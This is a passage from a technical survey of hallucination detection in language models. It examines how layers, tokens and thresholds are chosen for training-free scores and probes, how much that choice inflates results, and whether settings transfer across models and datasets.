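Agarwal and colleagues provide a way to test this. Suppose someone chooses among $F$ scoring functions using $N$ labelled answers, a share $\rho$ of which are hallucinated. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured AUROC of the chosen function differs from its true AUROC by less than

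$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln F+\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)N}}.$$

The proof first bounds the error of one fixed function, then adds up the probabilities that each of the $F$ functions has an error above that bound. The sum is $F$ times the failure probability for one function, and this factor of $F$ becomes $\ln F$ in the formula. That term is proportional to the number of bits, $\log_2 F$, because $\ln F$ is about 0.69 times $\log_2 F$.

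With 1,000 labelled answers, half of them hallucinated, and $\delta=0.05$, the guaranteed margin is 0.086 for one fixed setting and 0.120, about 40 per cent wider, for a choice among 32. Guaranteeing a margin of 0.1 takes 738 labelled answers for a fixed setting and 1,431 for a choice among 32. If each of a probe's 4,096 weights could take only two values, there would be $2^{4096}$ possible probes, and the same guarantee would take about 570,000 answers. The argument about bits therefore holds for overfitting.

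The contrast with probes is less extreme in practice because the bound covers the worst case. For 32 useless layers and 1,000 answers, the average inflation is about 0.04, a third of the guaranteed margin. Probes also generalise much better than their number of weights suggests. Aiersilan's probes reached AUROCs above 0.9 on held-out answers after training on at most about 320 examples. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) can help explain such results because it bounds the error, including for AUROC, by how much a trained model reveals about its training data. A strongly regularised probe may reveal far less than 4,096 weights could hold.

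The larger weakness of the defence is that the number of bits limits how much selection alone can inflate a result, but not how much labels can really improve it. A few bits can contribute most of a detector's performance. For example, the sign is a single bit, but reversing it would raise HalluShift on HaluBench from far below chance to far above it.

### When a few labels are enough

How much the labels contribute depends on how much the layers differ. Suppose five layers share a true AUROC of 0.75 and the others are clearly worse. With 50 answers per class, Hanley and McNeil's formulas give each of the five a standard error of about 0.049. The best of the five would score about 0.77 if their errors had a correlation of 0.9, and up to 0.81 if the errors were independent. The excess over 0.75 is all inflation, since any of the five would work equally well on new data.

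Suppose one layer has a true AUROC of 0.80 and the other 31 have 0.55. If the layers' errors are independent, a search with 50 labelled answers per class finds the good layer about 99 per cent of the time. With 20 per class, it succeeds roughly three times in four, and with 10 it fails more often than not, because at least one of the 31 poor layers is likely to score higher by chance. Correlated errors would improve these odds. Sriramanan and colleagues' suggestion of choosing a layer from a small labelled sample is therefore reasonable when one region of the network is clearly better, but riskier when the curve of AUROC across layers is jagged, with narrow peaks.

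In this example, searching for the best layer with 50 answers per class causes little inflation, because the same layer scores highest almost every time. The search still raises the AUROC by 0.24, from an average of 0.56 for a layer picked at random to 0.80.

Researchers can estimate both quantities on real data by repeatedly splitting the labelled texts in half, choosing the layer on one half and measuring its AUROC on the other. The average drop in AUROC from the first half to the second estimates the inflation, which will be larger than for a search on the full set because each half is smaller. The chosen layer's held-out AUROC minus the average over all layers estimates how much the labels contributed. If that difference is close to zero, someone without labels could have picked almost any layer and obtained the same result. A large difference means that much of the result depended on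 the labels, even though they supplied only five bits of information.

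## Choosing the layer and tokens without labels

Plotting a layer curve requires labelled answers, so a score that uses no labels needs another way to choose its layer. The simplest is to fix a depth in advance. Other methods combine all the layers, or choose one by measuring the hidden states of unlabelled answers.

### Fixed depths and the last layer

Choosing the layer at a fixed fraction of the model's depth requires no computation, and everyone who uses the same fraction gets the same layer for a given model. The choice also adapts to model size, since half the depth is layer 16 of 32 or layer 40 of 80. Chen and colleagues' half-depth rule for EigenScore did well on their own models, but the best layer varies between models and datasets, and a fixed fraction can't adjust for that.

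*PARALLAX* uses the layers between 60 and 85 per cent of the network's depth, on the grounds that information about truth is in the upper part of the network while the final layers mostly predict the next token. According to the paper, the researchers chose these fractions before seeing any results and kept them for all twelve models. The rule therefore belongs to the first degree of label use, though readers have to take the timing on trust.

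The same paper tests one probe that reads three fixed layers, at 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the model's depth, and another, SAPLMA, that reads a single layer chosen by cross-validation on labelled answers. The fixed-layer probe's AUROC, averaged over the twelve models, was 0.718 on TruthfulQA and 0.883 on HaluBench, compared with 0.706 and 0.879 for SAPLMA. The comparison isn't clean, because three layers hold more information than one, and the paper elsewhere describes SAPLMA as reading the last layer. Still, using fixed depths did not visibly hurt probe performance. The training-free HalluShift score also used fixed depths, but it fell well below chance on HaluBench.

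Using the last layer requires even less of a decision, and that layer feeds directly into the model's choice of words. The usual objection is that a hidden state tuned to predict the next word may have lost information about whether the answer is right. EigenScore did badly at the last layer in Chen and colleagues' layer plot. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* found that probes on the last layer did worse on average than probes on a selected intermediate layer. The same paper has a counterexample from images, where a classifier's accuracy rose all the way to the final block. Although the last layer is a poor default, Aiersilan's attention entropy also did best there in some cases.

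### Averaging over layers

Averaging a score over all layers removes the need to choose one. This works well if many layers carry the signal and their errors are independent, but the errors of neighbouring layers tend to be correlated.

Suppose that hallucination raises the score by one standard deviation at 8 of 32 layers and has no effect at the other 24. The score from one of those 8 layers has an AUROC of 0.76. Averaging all 32 layers reduces the shift to 0.25. If the layers' errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 0.18 and the AUROC rises to 0.84. If every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.95 and the AUROC falls to 0.57, about what a randomly chosen layer would give on average.

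This example assumes that scores have the same spread at every layer. The Hidden Score depends on the lengths of the vectors, so its spread can differ between layers, and layers with more variable scores would dominate a plain average. Standardising each layer's scores on unlabelled texts fixes this, but good layers will still cancel each other out if hallucinations raise the score at some layers and lower it at others.

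Averaging over attention heads can cause the same dilution. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) measured the attention weight from each token to the token before it. In the head with the highest average weight in each layer, this weight differed clearly between correct and incorrect answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging over all heads in the layer hid most of the difference.

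### Criteria computed from the hidden states

Another approach is to measure a property of the hidden states at every layer and pick the layer where it is highest or lowest. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* compares several such criteria, three of which need no labels and come from earlier work.

**RankMe** estimates how many directions the hidden states of a dataset occupy. It stacks one vector per text into a matrix, divides each singular value by their sum to get shares $p_k$, and computes

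$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

Three equal singular values give 3, while values of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.8. The rule picks the layer with the highest value, because points spread over more dimensions are more likely to be separable by a flat boundary.

**Curvature** treats the hidden states of successive tokens as a path and averages the angle by which the path turns at each step, so a straight path scores 0 degrees. The rule picks the layer with the lowest average, on the hypothesis that this layer has discarded redundant information.

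**Intrinsic dimension** is the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. The researchers estimate it with a method called TwoNN, which uses only each text's two nearest neighbours. Let $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ be the distances from text $i$'s hidden state to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the dataset, and let $\mu_i=r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}$. If the data have dimension $d$ and roughly constant density around each point, then, as *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) sets out,

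$$F(\mu)=1-\mu^{-d},\qquad -\log(1-F(\mu))=d\log\mu,$$

where $F(\mu)$ is the share of texts whose ratio is at most $\mu$. Plotting the left side of the second equation against $\log\mu$ gives a straight line whose slope is $d$. The reason this works is that volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions, so the second neighbour is barely farther away than the first. The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 for two dimensions and only 1.035 for twenty.

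The other three criteria need labels because they depend on a probe's errors. Validation loss is a trained probe's error on held-out labelled answers, and the rule picks the layer where it is lowest. Relative gradient norm divides the size of the gradient (the direction and amount by which training would change the probe's weights) by the size of the weights. Signal-to-noise ratio measures how consistent the gradients are. For both, the rule picks the layer with the highest value.

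### The first effective peak of intrinsic dimension

Picking the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension often led to very late layers. The researchers noticed that the curve tended to have one peak in the middle of the network and another, often higher, near the output. They hypothesised that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects the return of surface details about wording, as the model prepares to write the next token. Their own rule, First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID), therefore looks for the first peak:

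1. Compute the TwoNN dimension $d_\ell$ at every layer, using one chosen token per text.
2. List the local peaks, meaning the layers whose dimension is higher than that of their neighbours.
3. Going from shallow to deep, look $w$ layers ahead of each peak, or as far as the last layer. Discard the peak if the dimension rises without a break from the layer after the peak to the end of this window and ends higher than the peak itself.
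4. Pick the earliest peak that survives. If none does, pick the shallowest peak.

Here is an invented curve for a model with 12 layers:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 6 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 17 | 21 | 19 |

The peaks are at layers 2, 7 and 11. With $w=3$, the window after layer 2 contains 8, 10 and 13. These values rise without a break and end above 9, so FEPoID rejects layer 2. The window after layer 7 contains 16, 14 and 17, which dips and ends below 18, so layer 7 remains and FEPoID picks it. Choosing the maximum would have selected layer 11.

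With $w=7$, the window after layer 2 extends to layer 9 and includes the fall from 18 to 14. This fall interrupts the rise, so layer 2 is not filtered out and FEPoID selects it instead. A larger $w$ can therefore make the rule more likely to accept an early bump, even though the rule is described as a filter for such bumps.

### Results with trained probes

The researchers tested each criterion by training a probe at the layer it picked. The table gives average AUROCs over five question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets, using the last generated token and $w=7$.

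| Criterion | Needs labels | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | No | 0.7253 | 0.8531 | 0.6080 | 0.7711 |
| Maximum intrinsic dimension | No | 0.6843 | 0.8071 | 0.5997 | 0.7342 |
| Curvature | No | 0.6970 | 0.8472 | 0.5708 | 0.7409 |
| RankMe | No | 0.6860 | 0.7394 | 0.5924 | 0.7009 |
| Validation loss | Yes | 0.7250 | 0.8457 | 0.5910 | 0.7116 |
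| Relative gradient norm | Yes | 0.6879 | 0.7713 | 0.5767 | 0.7297 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Yes | 0.6028 | 0.7436 | 0.5501 | 0.7098 |

The models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. On questions, FEPoID roughly matches validation loss, and the average difference of 0.0003 on Llama is too small to be meaningful. The results on Llama vary by dataset, however. Validation loss led to a better layer on TriviaQA, while FEPoID did better on SQuAD and HotpotQA.

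FEPoID's advantage is clearest for summaries with Mistral, where it beats the next-best criterion by 0.030. For summaries with Llama, every criterion picks a layer that gives a weak detector, and FEPoID's lead of 0.008 over maximum intrinsic dimension could easily be noise.

On other Llama models, again without truncation, the averages over the five question-answering datasets were:

| Model | FEPoID | Validation loss | Maximum intrinsic dimension |
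|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.7895 | 0.7853 | 0.7373 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7542 | 0.7536 | 0.7238 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.7061 | 0.7105 | 0.6476 |

Avoiding the late peak sometimes makes a large difference. On TriviaQA with the base 8B model, AUROC was 0.618 at the layer with the highest dimension and 0.814 at FEPoID's layer. Validation loss did slightly better than FEPoID on the smallest model, so the paper's claim that FEPoID outperforms everything on these models is too strong. FEPoID does about as well as validation loss and needs no labels to pick the layer, which is still a good result.

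The rule's savings are less obvious. Finding the layer took about 10 seconds for FEPoID and 30 for validation loss, so the difference in computing time hardly matters. Each question-answering probe also needed 9,000 labelled answers for training and 1,000 for validation, and someone who already has those labels can use them to pick the layer. A label-free rule would be much more valuable for a training-free score, whose user may have no labels at all.

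### Reasons for caution about the peak

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* introduces FEPoID, which the researchers devised after examining curves of intrinsic dimension for the question-answering datasets. The figure with those curves also shows AUROC at each layer. The rule uses no labels when it runs, but the choice of the first peak may have drawn on the test labels of the main results, which would place it at the fourth degree for those datasets. The summaries and the other Llama models are a fresher test. The abstract on the conference page mentions only two architectures and five datasets, which suggests that the researchers added the rest after settling on the rule.

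The window $w$ must also be chosen. It was set to 7 for most models but 3 for the 1B model, and the main description gives no procedure for choosing it. In the ablation, performance was stable over a wide range of $w$, except on TriviaQA with truncated answers, where larger values did visibly better. This gives some support for keeping $w=7$ on a similar model, but the ablation measured AUROC on the same benchmarks. Since the smaller model used a different value, it is also unclear what $w$ should be for a model with 80 layers.

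Other studies don't always find two peaks. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* reports a single peak in the middle-to-deep part of its models, followed by a gradual decline. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the dimension rose and then fell in six small models, peaking at about 19 to 22. On a smooth curve with one peak, FEPoID selection gives the same layer as taking the maximum. The second peak may depend on the model, or on using the last token of an answer.

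There is also disagreement about where on the curve to look:

- *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) describes the peak as an approximate border between layers that do poorly on language tasks and layers that do fairly well. That makes the peak a starting point for the search, and the best layer could come later.
- *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) expects the most meaningful representations at the low point after the first peak. This low point was well defined in image models, but protein models had a plateau there.
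- *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that a linear probe on an image model did best at the low point between two peaks, and suggests that intrinsic dimension could help to select layers without labels.

The last two concern images and proteins, so they don't contradict the hallucination results. But they show that a researcher can justify choosing either the peak or the trough of the same curve, and one who has seen the labels can choose whichever fits them.

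There is little evidence that the layer FEPoID chooses captures meaning better than its neighbours. The researchers trained probes at that layer and at those up to three layers away, on three tasks unrelated to hallucination. For news topics, all seven layers scored between 0.9828 and 0.9837. For categories of Wikipedia entries, the layer before the chosen one did slightly better. The chosen layer came first alone only at detecting a word swapped for a random one, with 0.825 against 0.823 for the runner-up.

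Too small a sample can make the choice of layer unreliable. The researchers computed intrinsic dimension on 10,000 unlabelled answers per question-answering dataset. Under TwoNN's assumptions, the relative error of an efficient estimate is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 1 per cent for 10,000 texts and 10 per cent for 100. With 100 texts and a true dimension of 20, the error is about 2 at each layer, which is enough to create or erase a small peak. Repeating the calculation on random subsets of the texts would show whether the chosen layer is stable.

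### Label-free rules on training-free scores

None of the FEPoID results show that it picks good layers for EigenScore or the Hidden Score, because the best layer for a probe poorly predicts the best layer for a formula. TwoNN also measures how answers to different questions vary, whereas EigenScore measures how answers to one question vary and the Hidden Score measures how the tokens of one text vary. A layer could spread answers to different questions over many dimensions while giving ten conflicting answers to one question similar vectors.

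The closest thing to a direct test uses local intrinsic dimension (LID) as the score itself. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, estimate it for each answer from the distances $Q_1,\dots,Q_T$ to its $T$ nearest neighbours:

$$m=\frac{T-1}{\sum_{j<T}(\log Q_T-\log Q_j)}.$$

A high local intrinsic dimension (LID) should indicate a hallucination, because an invented continuation mixes the patterns of human text with those of the model. The method sums the LID of all test answers at each layer and selects the layer just after the one with the highest total. With a corrected LID estimate, this gave average AUROCs of 0.746 for Llama-2-7B and 0.764 for Llama-2-13B on four question-answering datasets.

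The sum can be computed without labels, but the choice to add a layer relied on them. Yin and colleagues added it because their plots for Llama-2-7B showed AUROC following the LID curve with a delay of one or two layers. Those plots cover the same four datasets as the results, so the "plus one" is at the fourth degree for the 7B figures. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* tested LID with this rule on newer models and found much worse results, with averages near chance and far below the oracle layer, even though Yin and colleagues had also used three of its five datasets. A late second peak might explain this, since a rule based on the maximum would then pick a layer at the wrong end of the network.

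Vazhentsev and colleagues give a more encouraging example, for attention heads. Their training-free score, RAUQ, picks one head in each layer separately for every answer, namely the head that puts the most weight on the preceding token on average. It then computes a confidence for each token $y_i$ at layer $\ell$,

$$c_\ell(y_i)=\alpha P(y_i)+(1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_\ell(y_{i-1}),$$

where $P(y_i)$ is the probability the model gave the token, $a_i$ is the chosen head's weight on the preceding token, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first token's confidence is just its probability. Suppose $\alpha=0.5$, the first token has a probability of 0.9 and the second has 0.8. If the head's weight is 0.5, the second token's confidence is 0.625. If the weight drops to 0.1, the confidence drops to 0.445. Each layer's uncertainty is the average of $-\log c_\ell$ over the tokens, and the final score is the highest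 uncertainty among the layers.

Taking this maximum does not cause selection inflation, because it depends only on the answer's own numbers, not on labels. The researchers also compared their rule with a single head chosen on 100 labelled validation examples per task, and describe the label-free choice as near-optimal. The idea for the rule came from comparing correct and incorrect answers, though, and $\alpha$ and the set of layers in the maximum still need setting. Even so, other training-free scores need this kind of comparison with a label-based choice.

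It doesn't validate the same head rule for LLM-Check's Attention Score. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe that score as using weights on preceding tokens, but its formula uses each token's weight on itself. RAUQ also treats low weights as a warning, whereas LLM-Check treats high weights as one.

The missing test for EigenScore and the Hidden Score would be easy to run. A researcher could compute the score at every layer, use each label-free rule to pick a layer, and only then use labels to compare the AUROC at the chosen layers with the AUROC at the oracle layer and with the average over all layers, which is the expected result of picking a layer at random.

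### Choosing the tokens

Intrinsic dimension does not seem to help with choosing tokens. In the FEPoID paper, probes improved markedly when they used the end of the first sentence instead of the last generated token, but the intrinsic dimension at the selected layers hardly changed. The separation between the hidden states of correct and hallucinated answers did change, but measuring it requires labels.

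Reading a sample of unlabelled answers is more useful. If many of them reach the generation limit or continue after answering the question, the last token is a bad choice, and seeing this doesn't require knowing which answers are right. In that case, the end of the first sentence is a sensible choice for short factual answers. The token has to be chosen before the layer, because changing the token changes the hidden states that FEPoID and similar criteria use to pick a layer.

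## Testing whether settings transfer to another model or dataset

A layer chosen on one set of labelled answers may suit only those questions and that model. A transfer test checks for this by applying the settings chosen on one model and dataset (the source), unchanged, to other models or datasets (the targets). Held-out answers from the same dataset can't reveal the problem, because they share its topics, prompts and style of answer.

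### Building a transfer matrix

The test has four steps:

1. Choose every setting on validation data from the source, including the sign and the threshold.
2. Run the frozen score on test data from each target.
3. Choose the settings again on each target's own validation data, and run that version on the same test data.
4. Repeat with each model or dataset as the source.

*ICR Probe* (2025), which tests trained detectors, uses a convenient layout for the results. Each row is the dataset that supplied the training data, each column is the dataset used for testing, and each cell holds an AUROC. For a training-free score, the rows are the datasets that supplied the settings. The diagonal holds the results with settings tuned on the target, and the transfer loss from source $s$ to target $t$ is the difference between two cells in the same column:

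$$\text{loss}_{s\to t}=A_{t\to t}-A_{s\to t}.$$

The targets in a row also differ in difficulty, so comparing scores across the row doesn't measure transfer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) gives an example with sparse probes on Gemma 3 4B. A probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where chance is 0.5. The paper points out that this is higher than the probe's 0.811 on TriviaQA. But a probe trained on BioASQ scored 0.969 on BioASQ, so the transfer loss is about 0.10.

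Tuning on the target's test set would inflate the diagonal scores through selection and make the loss from transfer look too large. A row for a label-free rule, such as using the middle layer, is also a useful baseline. If the transferred settings do no better than that rule, tuning on the source labels gave no benefit on the target.

For transfer between models, the layer should be specified as a fraction of the model's depth. Attention heads have no counterpart in another model, so a score that uses particular heads needs a rule for choosing heads in the new model.

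### Layer, sign and threshold

A poor layer lowers the AUROC on the target, and a reversed sign pushes it below 0.5, but a threshold that no longer fits doesn't affect it. Suppose scores on the source are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for correct answers, a mean of 1 for hallucinations, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The AUROC is 0.76, and a threshold of 0.5 catches 69 per cent of hallucinations while flagging 31 per cent of correct answers. If every score on the target is 2 points higher, the AUROC is still 0.76, but the same threshold flags 93 per cent of correct answers.

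A transfer test should therefore report the share of hallucinations caught and the share of correct answers flagged at the frozen threshold. A researcher can find out which setting failed by retuning the threshold, then the sign, then the layer on the target's validation data, and noting how much each step helps. Standardising the scores on unlabelled target texts would undo the shift in this example, but only because the share of hallucinations stayed the same. If the target had many more hallucinations, they would raise the average score and the threshold would be too high.

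### ReDeEP on two datasets

*ReDeEP* (2024) detects hallucinations in answers that a model bases on retrieved documents. It assumes that the model hallucinates when it relies too little on the documents and too much on what it learned in training. For a response $r$, the score is

$$\mathcal H(r)=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t\in r}\Big(\alpha\sum_{\ell\in F}P_t^{\ell}-\beta\sum_{(\ell,h)\in A}E_t^{\ell,h}\Big).$$

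$P$ measures how much knowledge the feed-forward block of layer $\ell$ (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) adds at token $t$. $E$ measures how much the response draws on the document text that head $h$ attends to. The settings to choose are the set of layers $F$, the set of heads $A$, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The researchers used hallucination labels to identify the layers and heads.

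Changing the ratio of $\beta$ to $\alpha$ can change how responses rank. Suppose $\alpha=1$, and one response totals 0.6 for learned knowledge and 0.9 for use of the documents, while another totals 0.5 for each. With $\beta=0.2$, the first scores 0.42 and the second 0.40. With $\beta=1$, they score −0.3 and 0, so the order reverses.

These settings vary a lot. For Mistral-7B, *SEReDeEP* (2025), which builds on ReDeEP, uses three heads, two feed-forward layers and $\beta=1$ on the RAGTruth dataset, but five heads, fifteen layers and $\beta=1.6$ on HalluRAG.

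*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how well ReDeEP's settings transfer between datasets. It used LLaMA-3 8B with RAGTruth and Dolly, a set of summarisation, question-answering and information-extraction tasks.

| Settings tuned on | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.7541 | 0.5005 |
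| Dolly | 0.7230 | 0.6223 |

The transfer loss is 0.031 on RAGTruth and 0.122 on Dolly, where the settings chosen on RAGTruth do no better than chance. ReDeEP trains no classifier, but its settings still reflected the dataset they were chosen on.

The size of the loss on Dolly is uncertain. The published recall and F1 figures are consistent with a dataset containing 38 hallucinated responses, and with so few, the 95 per cent interval for an AUROC near chance is at least ±0.09. Dubanowska and colleagues also note that the ReDeEP paper used all of Dolly as its test set. If the Dolly settings were chosen on those same responses, that choice inflated the 0.6223.

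The same figures imply that the detector caught 33 of the 38 hallucinations with either set of settings, while false alarms rose from 42 to 51, so recall alone would not have shown the failure. Dubanowska and colleagues attribute the high recall to ReDeEP's low threshold of about 0.15.

The small loss on RAGTruth isn't good evidence of transfer either. RAGTruth mixes three tasks, and LLaMA-3 8B hallucinated in 88 per cent of its responses when describing a business from structured data, 52 per cent when answering questions and 22 per cent when summarising. Simply flagging every response to the structured-data task gives an AUROC of about 0.71 or 0.73, depending on which of two conflicting tables is used. Within each task, ReDeEP's own AUROC is only 0.508 for structured data, 0.597 for question answering and 0.559 for summarising. Dolly's settings could therefore reach 0.723 on the whole dataset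 mostly by distinguishing the tasks. Reporting AUROC separately for each task would show whether the settings also help detect hallucinations within a task.

ReDeEP gives SQuAD results in two tables, one for SQuAD itself and one for transfer from RAGTruth. With LLaMA-2 7B, the AUROC is 0.5163 in both, but the share of hallucinations caught is 97 per cent in one table and 71 per cent in the other. With LLaMA-3 8B, the AUROC is 0.5851 in both, and the shares are 88 and 76 per cent. Since the AUROCs agree to four digits, probably only the threshold changed. If so, these results don't test whether the layers and heads transfer.

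Dubanowska and colleagues recommend that researchers train or tune a detector on one dataset and evaluate it on another, explicitly including unsupervised methods such as ReDeEP. This makes sense for any score whose settings are chosen using labels. Researchers still need the result with settings tuned on the new dataset, because a low AUROC there could mean that its hallucinations are hard to detect.

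### Shifts between domains

Settings can fail to transfer even between types of question within one dataset. Yeats and colleagues built responses with numerical answers in three domains: multiplication, the years of historical events, and counting how often a word appears in a sequence. They made some responses wrong by changing the number, then used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compute the Hidden Score, the Attention Score, and matrix entropy, which measures how evenly the eigenvalues behind the Hidden Score are spread. The table gives AUROCs for the largest errors, with the best layer (counting from 0) in brackets.

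| Score | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Score | 0.92 (30) | 0.69 (16) | 0.53 (14) | 0.57 (30) |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 (30) | 0.56 (16) | 0.53 (30) | 0.56 (30) |
| Attention Score | 0.86 (31) | 0.75 (16) | 0.65 (16) | 0.60 (30) |

The best layer is near the end of the network for multiplication and near the middle for history, and it depends more on the domain than on the choice of score. The table gives only the best layer's result in each case, so it doesn't show how much performance on history would drop if one used the best layer for multiplication.

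Pooling the domains lowers the AUROC because the scores differ more between domains than between right and wrong answers. If three equally large domains had the same share of hallucinations and their scores didn't overlap at all, a random hallucinated answer and a random correct one would come from the same domain a third of the time. The rest of the time, the domain alone would decide which scored higher, and the hallucinated one would win half of those comparisons. The pooled AUROC would therefore be

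$$\tfrac13\times(\text{mean AUROC within domains})+\tfrac23\times 0.5.$$

This gives 0.57 for the Hidden Score, 0.56 for matrix entropy and 0.58 for the Attention Score, close to the published 0.57, 0.56 and 0.60. On the mixed data, the scores seem mostly to sort responses by domain. On RAGTruth, sorting by task has the opposite effect and raises the AUROC, because hallucination rates differ greatly between tasks.

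Yeats and colleagues correct for the domain by comparing each response with altered copies of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer and compute the score $f$ for all six copies. The normalised score is

$$f^*=\frac{f-\mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ is the copies' mean score and $s$ is their standard deviation. If the response scores 2.0 and the copies average 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, then $f^*=-4$. A correct answer should score below its altered copies in any domain, so correct answers end up at similar values and one threshold could serve all three domains.

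On the smallest errors with all domains pooled, normalisation raised the AUROC of the Hidden Score and matrix entropy by 0.40, to 0.96, and that of the Attention Score by 0.34, to 0.89. It requires no correctness labels, but someone has to locate the answer, invent plausible alternatives and run the model on each copy. This is easy for numbers but much harder for an open-ended explanation. The test may also have favoured normalisation, because if an answer is wrong by 1, 2 or 5, one of the altered copies contains the correct number. The results come from the best layers, so normalisation doesn't remove the need to choose a layer.

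### EigenScore's middle layer on CoQA

EigenScore's middle-layer rule can be used to test transfer between models, because two studies have applied the same rule to the same CoQA questions. Chen and colleagues reported the original results, judging correctness by sentence similarity, and *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* reported the later ones.

| Model | Study | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
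| LLaMA-7B | Original | 0.804 |
| LLaMA-13B | Original | 0.795 |
| OPT-6.7B | Original | 0.765 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Original | 0.786 |
| Falcon-7B | Original | 0.808 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Later | 0.525 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Later | 0.709 |

The rule transferred well across the five models in the original study. It would be easy to conclude that it fails on newer models, but several other things changed:

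- **Sampling.** The temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.0.
- **Answer length.** Llama often ran on to the later study's 30-token limit.
- **Correctness labels.** Instead of sentence similarity, the later study looked for an exact match and asked a language model to judge the remaining answers.
- **Implementation.** The original figures include the clipping of extreme values, which added 0.011 for LLaMA-7B. The later study's description of EigenScore doesn't mention clipping.
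- **Training.** The later models had been tuned to follow instructions.

Answer length explains much of the fall for Llama. Cutting answers at the first sentence raised Llama's AUROC from 0.525 to 0.736 at the same middle layer, closing three quarters of the gap to LLaMA-7B. For Mistral, which usually stops by itself, the AUROC stayed at 0.709.

The effect of the labels is harder to estimate, because new labels can move the result in either direction. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluated unsupervised detectors using a language model as judge instead of word overlap, and perplexity's AUROC on one dataset fell by as much as 45.9 per cent with a Mistral model. When Chen and colleagues switched to exact match, EigenScore's AUROC for LLaMA-7B on CoQA rose to 0.830.

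A researcher could isolate the layer's contribution by running the original setup on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing one item at a time, and plotting the layer curve after each change.

Some scores may perform almost as well with a layer chosen on another model or dataset. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) tested a score based on statistical dependence between hidden representations, computing it separately at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B and the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B. On SQuAD and Natural Questions, performance barely changed with the layer. The threshold could still need to change, as in the example where every score rose by 2.

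### Supervised probes across datasets

Supervised probes also transferred badly in experiments by Dubanowska and colleagues. The table shows their logistic regressions on LLaMA-2 7B, using the results for RAGTruth as a whole.

| Trained on | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| SQuAD | 0.448 | 0.686 |

On LLaMA-3 8B, the two transferred results were 0.537 on RAGTruth and 0.504 on SQuAD. The paper concludes that all the methods it examined perform close to random outside their training data.

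However, some of these AUROCs seem to come from yes-or-no predictions instead of continuous scores. For many logistic regressions, the AUROC equals the recall averaged over the two classes, as it would with yes-or-no predictions. Another classifier, trained on features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses a hidden state as many rarely active features), has an AUROC of exactly 0.5000 whenever it flags every response. An AUROC calculated this way drops when the threshold no longer fits the scores, even if the ranking stays the same. In the example where every score rose by 2, it would be 0.53 instead of 0.76. The near-chance results may therefore partly reflect poorly fitting thresholds.

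The supervised probe SAPLMA gives clearer evidence because its AUROC was probably computed from continuous scores. Otherwise, it would be 0.5 when SAPLMA flags everything. Trained on RAGTruth, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.749 there and 0.552 on SQuAD. ReDeEP did no better on SQuAD with the same model, at 0.516, so poor transfer alone doesn't favour either family.

Other studies have found that probes can transfer between datasets. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, all six transfers between three question-answering sets were above chance. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval, with four models reading the texts. The AUROCs were 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. The lower dialogue results may be because RAGTruth contains no dialogue. It does contain summaries, but the AUROCs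 for summaries were still 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on RAGTruth. The high question-answering results need some caution, because *PARALLAX* found that the wording of the answers alone can give a high AUROC on HaluEval.

Transfer between models is harder for probes. *CHORD* (2026) trained three kinds of supervised detector on Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B, whose hidden states have the same number of dimensions, and applied each detector directly to the other two models. Each did well on the model it was trained on but fell to near chance on the others. This is expected, because a probe's weights apply to individual coordinates of the hidden state, and separately trained models need not represent the same information in the same coordinates. A more realistic test would keep the probe's relative depth and token position but retrain its weights on labelled answers from the new model. EigenScore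 has no weights to retrain, so it can run on a new model without labels if its layer rule still works there. Turning its score into a yes-or-no decision would also require a threshold that suits the new model.

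## Comparing a training-free score with a supervised probe

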